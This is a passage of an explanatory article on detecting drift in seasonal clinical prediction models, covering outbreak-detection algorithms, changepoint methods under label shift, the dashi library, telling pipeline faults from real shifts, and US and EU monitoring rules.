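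However, the original detected more outbreaks, at 57% compared with 51% and 53%. It also detected outbreaks lasting 11 weeks or more about a week sooner. The comparison may have favored the revised algorithms, because its method of separating baseline from outbreaks resembles their seasonal model.

An operator can apply the same formula to the weekly number of flu calls or missing test results. Outbreak systems flag only high counts, but monitoring a model also requires a lower threshold, because a January with almost no flu calls may mean that a data feed has failed.

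The five-year baseline was of little use for COVID-19 because the disease was new. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for 316 English local authorities that used only the period from 15 to 56 days earlier, with an adjustment for the day of the week. Areas received a red rating if cases exceeded the threshold on at least two of the last 14 days, or were above the expected number on at least 12 of them. The second rule can pick up a small but persistent rise. However, any lasting change starts to enter this short baseline after two weeks.

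The system initially adjusted for the number of tests, which jumped in March 2021 when English secondary schools began regular rapid testing. When testing fell back about a week later, the share of positive tests rose and more areas turned red, so Simms and colleagues switched to case counts alone. An operator who monitors the share of flu calls can get a similar false alarm at Thanksgiving, when total visits fall.

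### Detecting a change in prevalence from scores

A classifier's scores can reveal a change in a disease's prevalence before any diagnosis arrives. In *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, Evans and G'Sell (2021) tested a detection method on dengue, a mosquito-borne infection that is seasonal but can also break out suddenly.

For each new patient, the method asks how much more likely the patient's features would be at a raised prevalence π₁ than at the usual prevalence π₀. Under label shift, this ratio depends only on A, the model's predicted probability of dengue:

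λ = [π₁/π₀ − (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)] × A + (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀).

For a rise in prevalence from 30% to 68%, the likelihood ratio for each patient is λ = 1.81A + 0.46, where A is the patient's predicted probability. A predicted probability of 90% gives a ratio of 2.09, and one of 10% gives 0.64. A predicted probability of 30%, the usual prevalence, gives exactly 1, so it is not evidence for or against the rise.

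The method multiplies these ratios together as patients arrive:

R_t = max(1, R_(t−1)) × λ_t.

The maximum stops a long quiet period from canceling out the first signs of an outbreak. The method raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold, which the operator chooses based on how many false alarms are acceptable.

Evans and G'Sell used records of 5,720 patients aged 15 or under with a fever at three Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had dengue. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the patients and resampled the rest to simulate an outbreak in which the share with dengue jumped to 68%. With a threshold that gave one false alarm per 500 patients on average, their method detected the jump from the classifier's predictions after about 26 patients. It would have needed 12 patients if it had used their true diagnoses, and 19 if it had used rapid antigen tests. The method worked equally well when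 it allowed for any new prevalence between 60% and 80%, so the operator does not need to guess the exact prevalence.

At a clinic with 100 patients a week, one false alarm per 500 patients would be one every five weeks. Halving the false alarm rate increased the delay to about 31 patients. If each further halving adds about as much, limiting the clinic to one false alarm a year would increase the delay to a little over 40 patients, which is still less than half a week.

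These delays apply when dengue's symptoms stay the same, as they did in the resampled data. In separate simulations, Evans and G'Sell let the features within each class change along with prevalence. The average delay rose from 29 cases to 70 when the change was mild. In the worst case it reached 541, longer than the average time between false alarms.

The method also assumes that the usual prevalence is constant, so it would raise an alarm at the start of every ordinary dengue season. To detect only unusual weeks, an operator could use the prior-odds rule to correct each patient's probability to the prevalence expected for that week, then replace π₀ with that same prevalence. Evans and G'Sell did not test this version.

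### Mapping the months with dashi

An operator with several years of data can also compare every month with every other month. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a free Python library that does this by calculating the Jensen–Shannon distance between each pair. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At the invented clinic, the distance between the mix of diagnoses in January and in June would be 0.73, and between two Januaries it would be 0.

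The library then draws a map with one point per month, placing similar months close together. Months from the same season form groups or a repeating loop, while a lasting change in the data appears as a jump to a new area.

Fernández-Narro and colleagues applied it to 2,574,230 emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain from 2014 to 2025, after a language model had converted the dispatchers' written notes into numbers. Warm and cold months separated along one direction of the map, although its only input was the text of the notes. The map also had an abrupt jump at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and record-storage system. Another change occurred in March 2020, when Spain's COVID-19 lockdown began, but the team has not established its cause.

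The team also trained models to recognize life-threatening calls. Those trained only on the earliest data, from before the change in record-keeping, performed worst on later years. But the team compared whole years, so the results do not show whether the seasonal difference in the notes affected accuracy.

For seasonal data, Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend reporting performance by season and adjusting alarm thresholds for the season. The library does not yet supply such thresholds, so someone has to interpret the map. This makes the library better suited to choosing baselines and reviewing past data than to raising weekly alarms.

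### Telling a season from a fault

When a value is unusual even for the time of year, the cause may be a change in the patients or a fault in the data pipeline. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because the software fails to match users with their listening records and enters zeros instead. The data may look the same in both cases, but more subscribers will leave only in the first.

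The team used two methods to estimate the model's current F1 score without new labels. The first assumes that the population has changed. Its average error was 0.01 when behavior had changed, but 0.16 when the matching had failed. The second assumes a recording fault, and its error was 0.05 when the matching had failed and 0.41 when behavior had changed. Assuming that performance had not changed gave errors of 0.09 and 0.12, so adjusting for the wrong cause was worse than not adjusting.

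An operator therefore needs evidence from the pipeline itself. The time of a table's last update, the share of records that fail to match and the units of each measurement are unlikely to vary with the seasons, so fixed limits work all year. If these checks are normal, the operator can then look for the same change in local surveillance data or at a nearby hospital. A real epidemic should appear there too, unlike a local software fault. If the cause is still unclear, a clinician can review a random sample of recent cases.

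### What to track, and when the labels arrive

The table lists the main quantities to monitor and a suitable baseline for each.

| Quantity | Compare with | Available | First response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update times, failed matches, units | Fixed limits | At once | Repair the pipeline |
| Main inputs and number of patients | Same hours or weeks of earlier cycles | At once | Check the pipeline, then who is arriving |
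| Average prediction and share of positive calls | Same weeks of earlier years, and local surveillance | At once | Estimate the current prevalence |
| Calibration and positive predictive value | Same months of earlier years | After labels arrive | Correct for prevalence, then check again |
| AUROC, sensitivity and specificity | Same months of earlier years | After labels arrive | Look for changed symptoms; consider retraining |

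Label delay limits the last two rows of the table most. If diagnoses take six weeks and flu peaks in the last week of December, the newest complete labels at the peak are from mid-November. A calibration problem at the peak would become visible only in February, when much of the season is over. Early labels can also mislead, because the first diagnoses to arrive may come from the sickest patients.

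Few patients have flu in summer, which also limits what an operator can learn from one month of data. If only 17 of a clinic's 430 patients in a month have flu, the operator may have to combine several months to get a useful estimate of the model's sensitivity.

A shift in the inputs does not prove that the model has become worse. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate tests for the two. The second test raises an alarm only if performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, which the operator sets according to what matters clinically:

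M_before − M_now > τ.

For a seasonal model, M_before should be the performance in the same season of earlier years. If sensitivity is normally 80% in winter and 88% in summer, comparing January's sensitivity with the annual average would falsely suggest a decline.

### Who should act on an alarm

Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, divide this work between two groups. In the first, data scientists monitor performance and update models, and clinicians advise them on what the clinic needs. The second group, made up of clinicians, health-information specialists and IT staff, tracks planned changes, such as new diagnostic codes, and investigates users' complaints. Hospitals have often relied on these complaints to find failing models, but Davis and colleagues argue that complaints should be the last resort, because by then patients may already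 be at risk and users may have lost trust.

A statistically significant change can trigger an update with no clinical value. At a large hospital, a shift of half a percentage point may be significant and still make no difference to any patient. A clinician should therefore help set the tolerances and decide whether to restrict the model's use while others look for the cause of a shift.

For a seasonal model, the second group can also keep a calendar of school holidays, expected epidemics and changes in testing policy, so engineers can check each alarm against it.

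### Monitoring rules in the United States and the European Union

A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a surveillance plan.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asks how organizations measure the performance of AI medical devices in use, what prompts a closer evaluation and how they respond when performance falls. It is not guidance and sets no requirements, and comments closed on December 1, 2025. It names changes in clinical practice, patient demographics and data inputs as causes of drift, but does not mention seasons. It also asks what timeframe organizations use to evaluate performance. For a seasonal disease, that timeframe should be at least a full year.

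US law also allows a manufacturer to describe future updates in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes a plan that includes seasonal recalibration, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each winter.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so hospitals and providers need to check which date applies to their product.

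Neither article mentions seasonal change. A provider could meet the wording of Article 72 with one annual performance figure, so a hospital that wants results for each season, or alarm thresholds that allow for winter, should ask for them in its contract.
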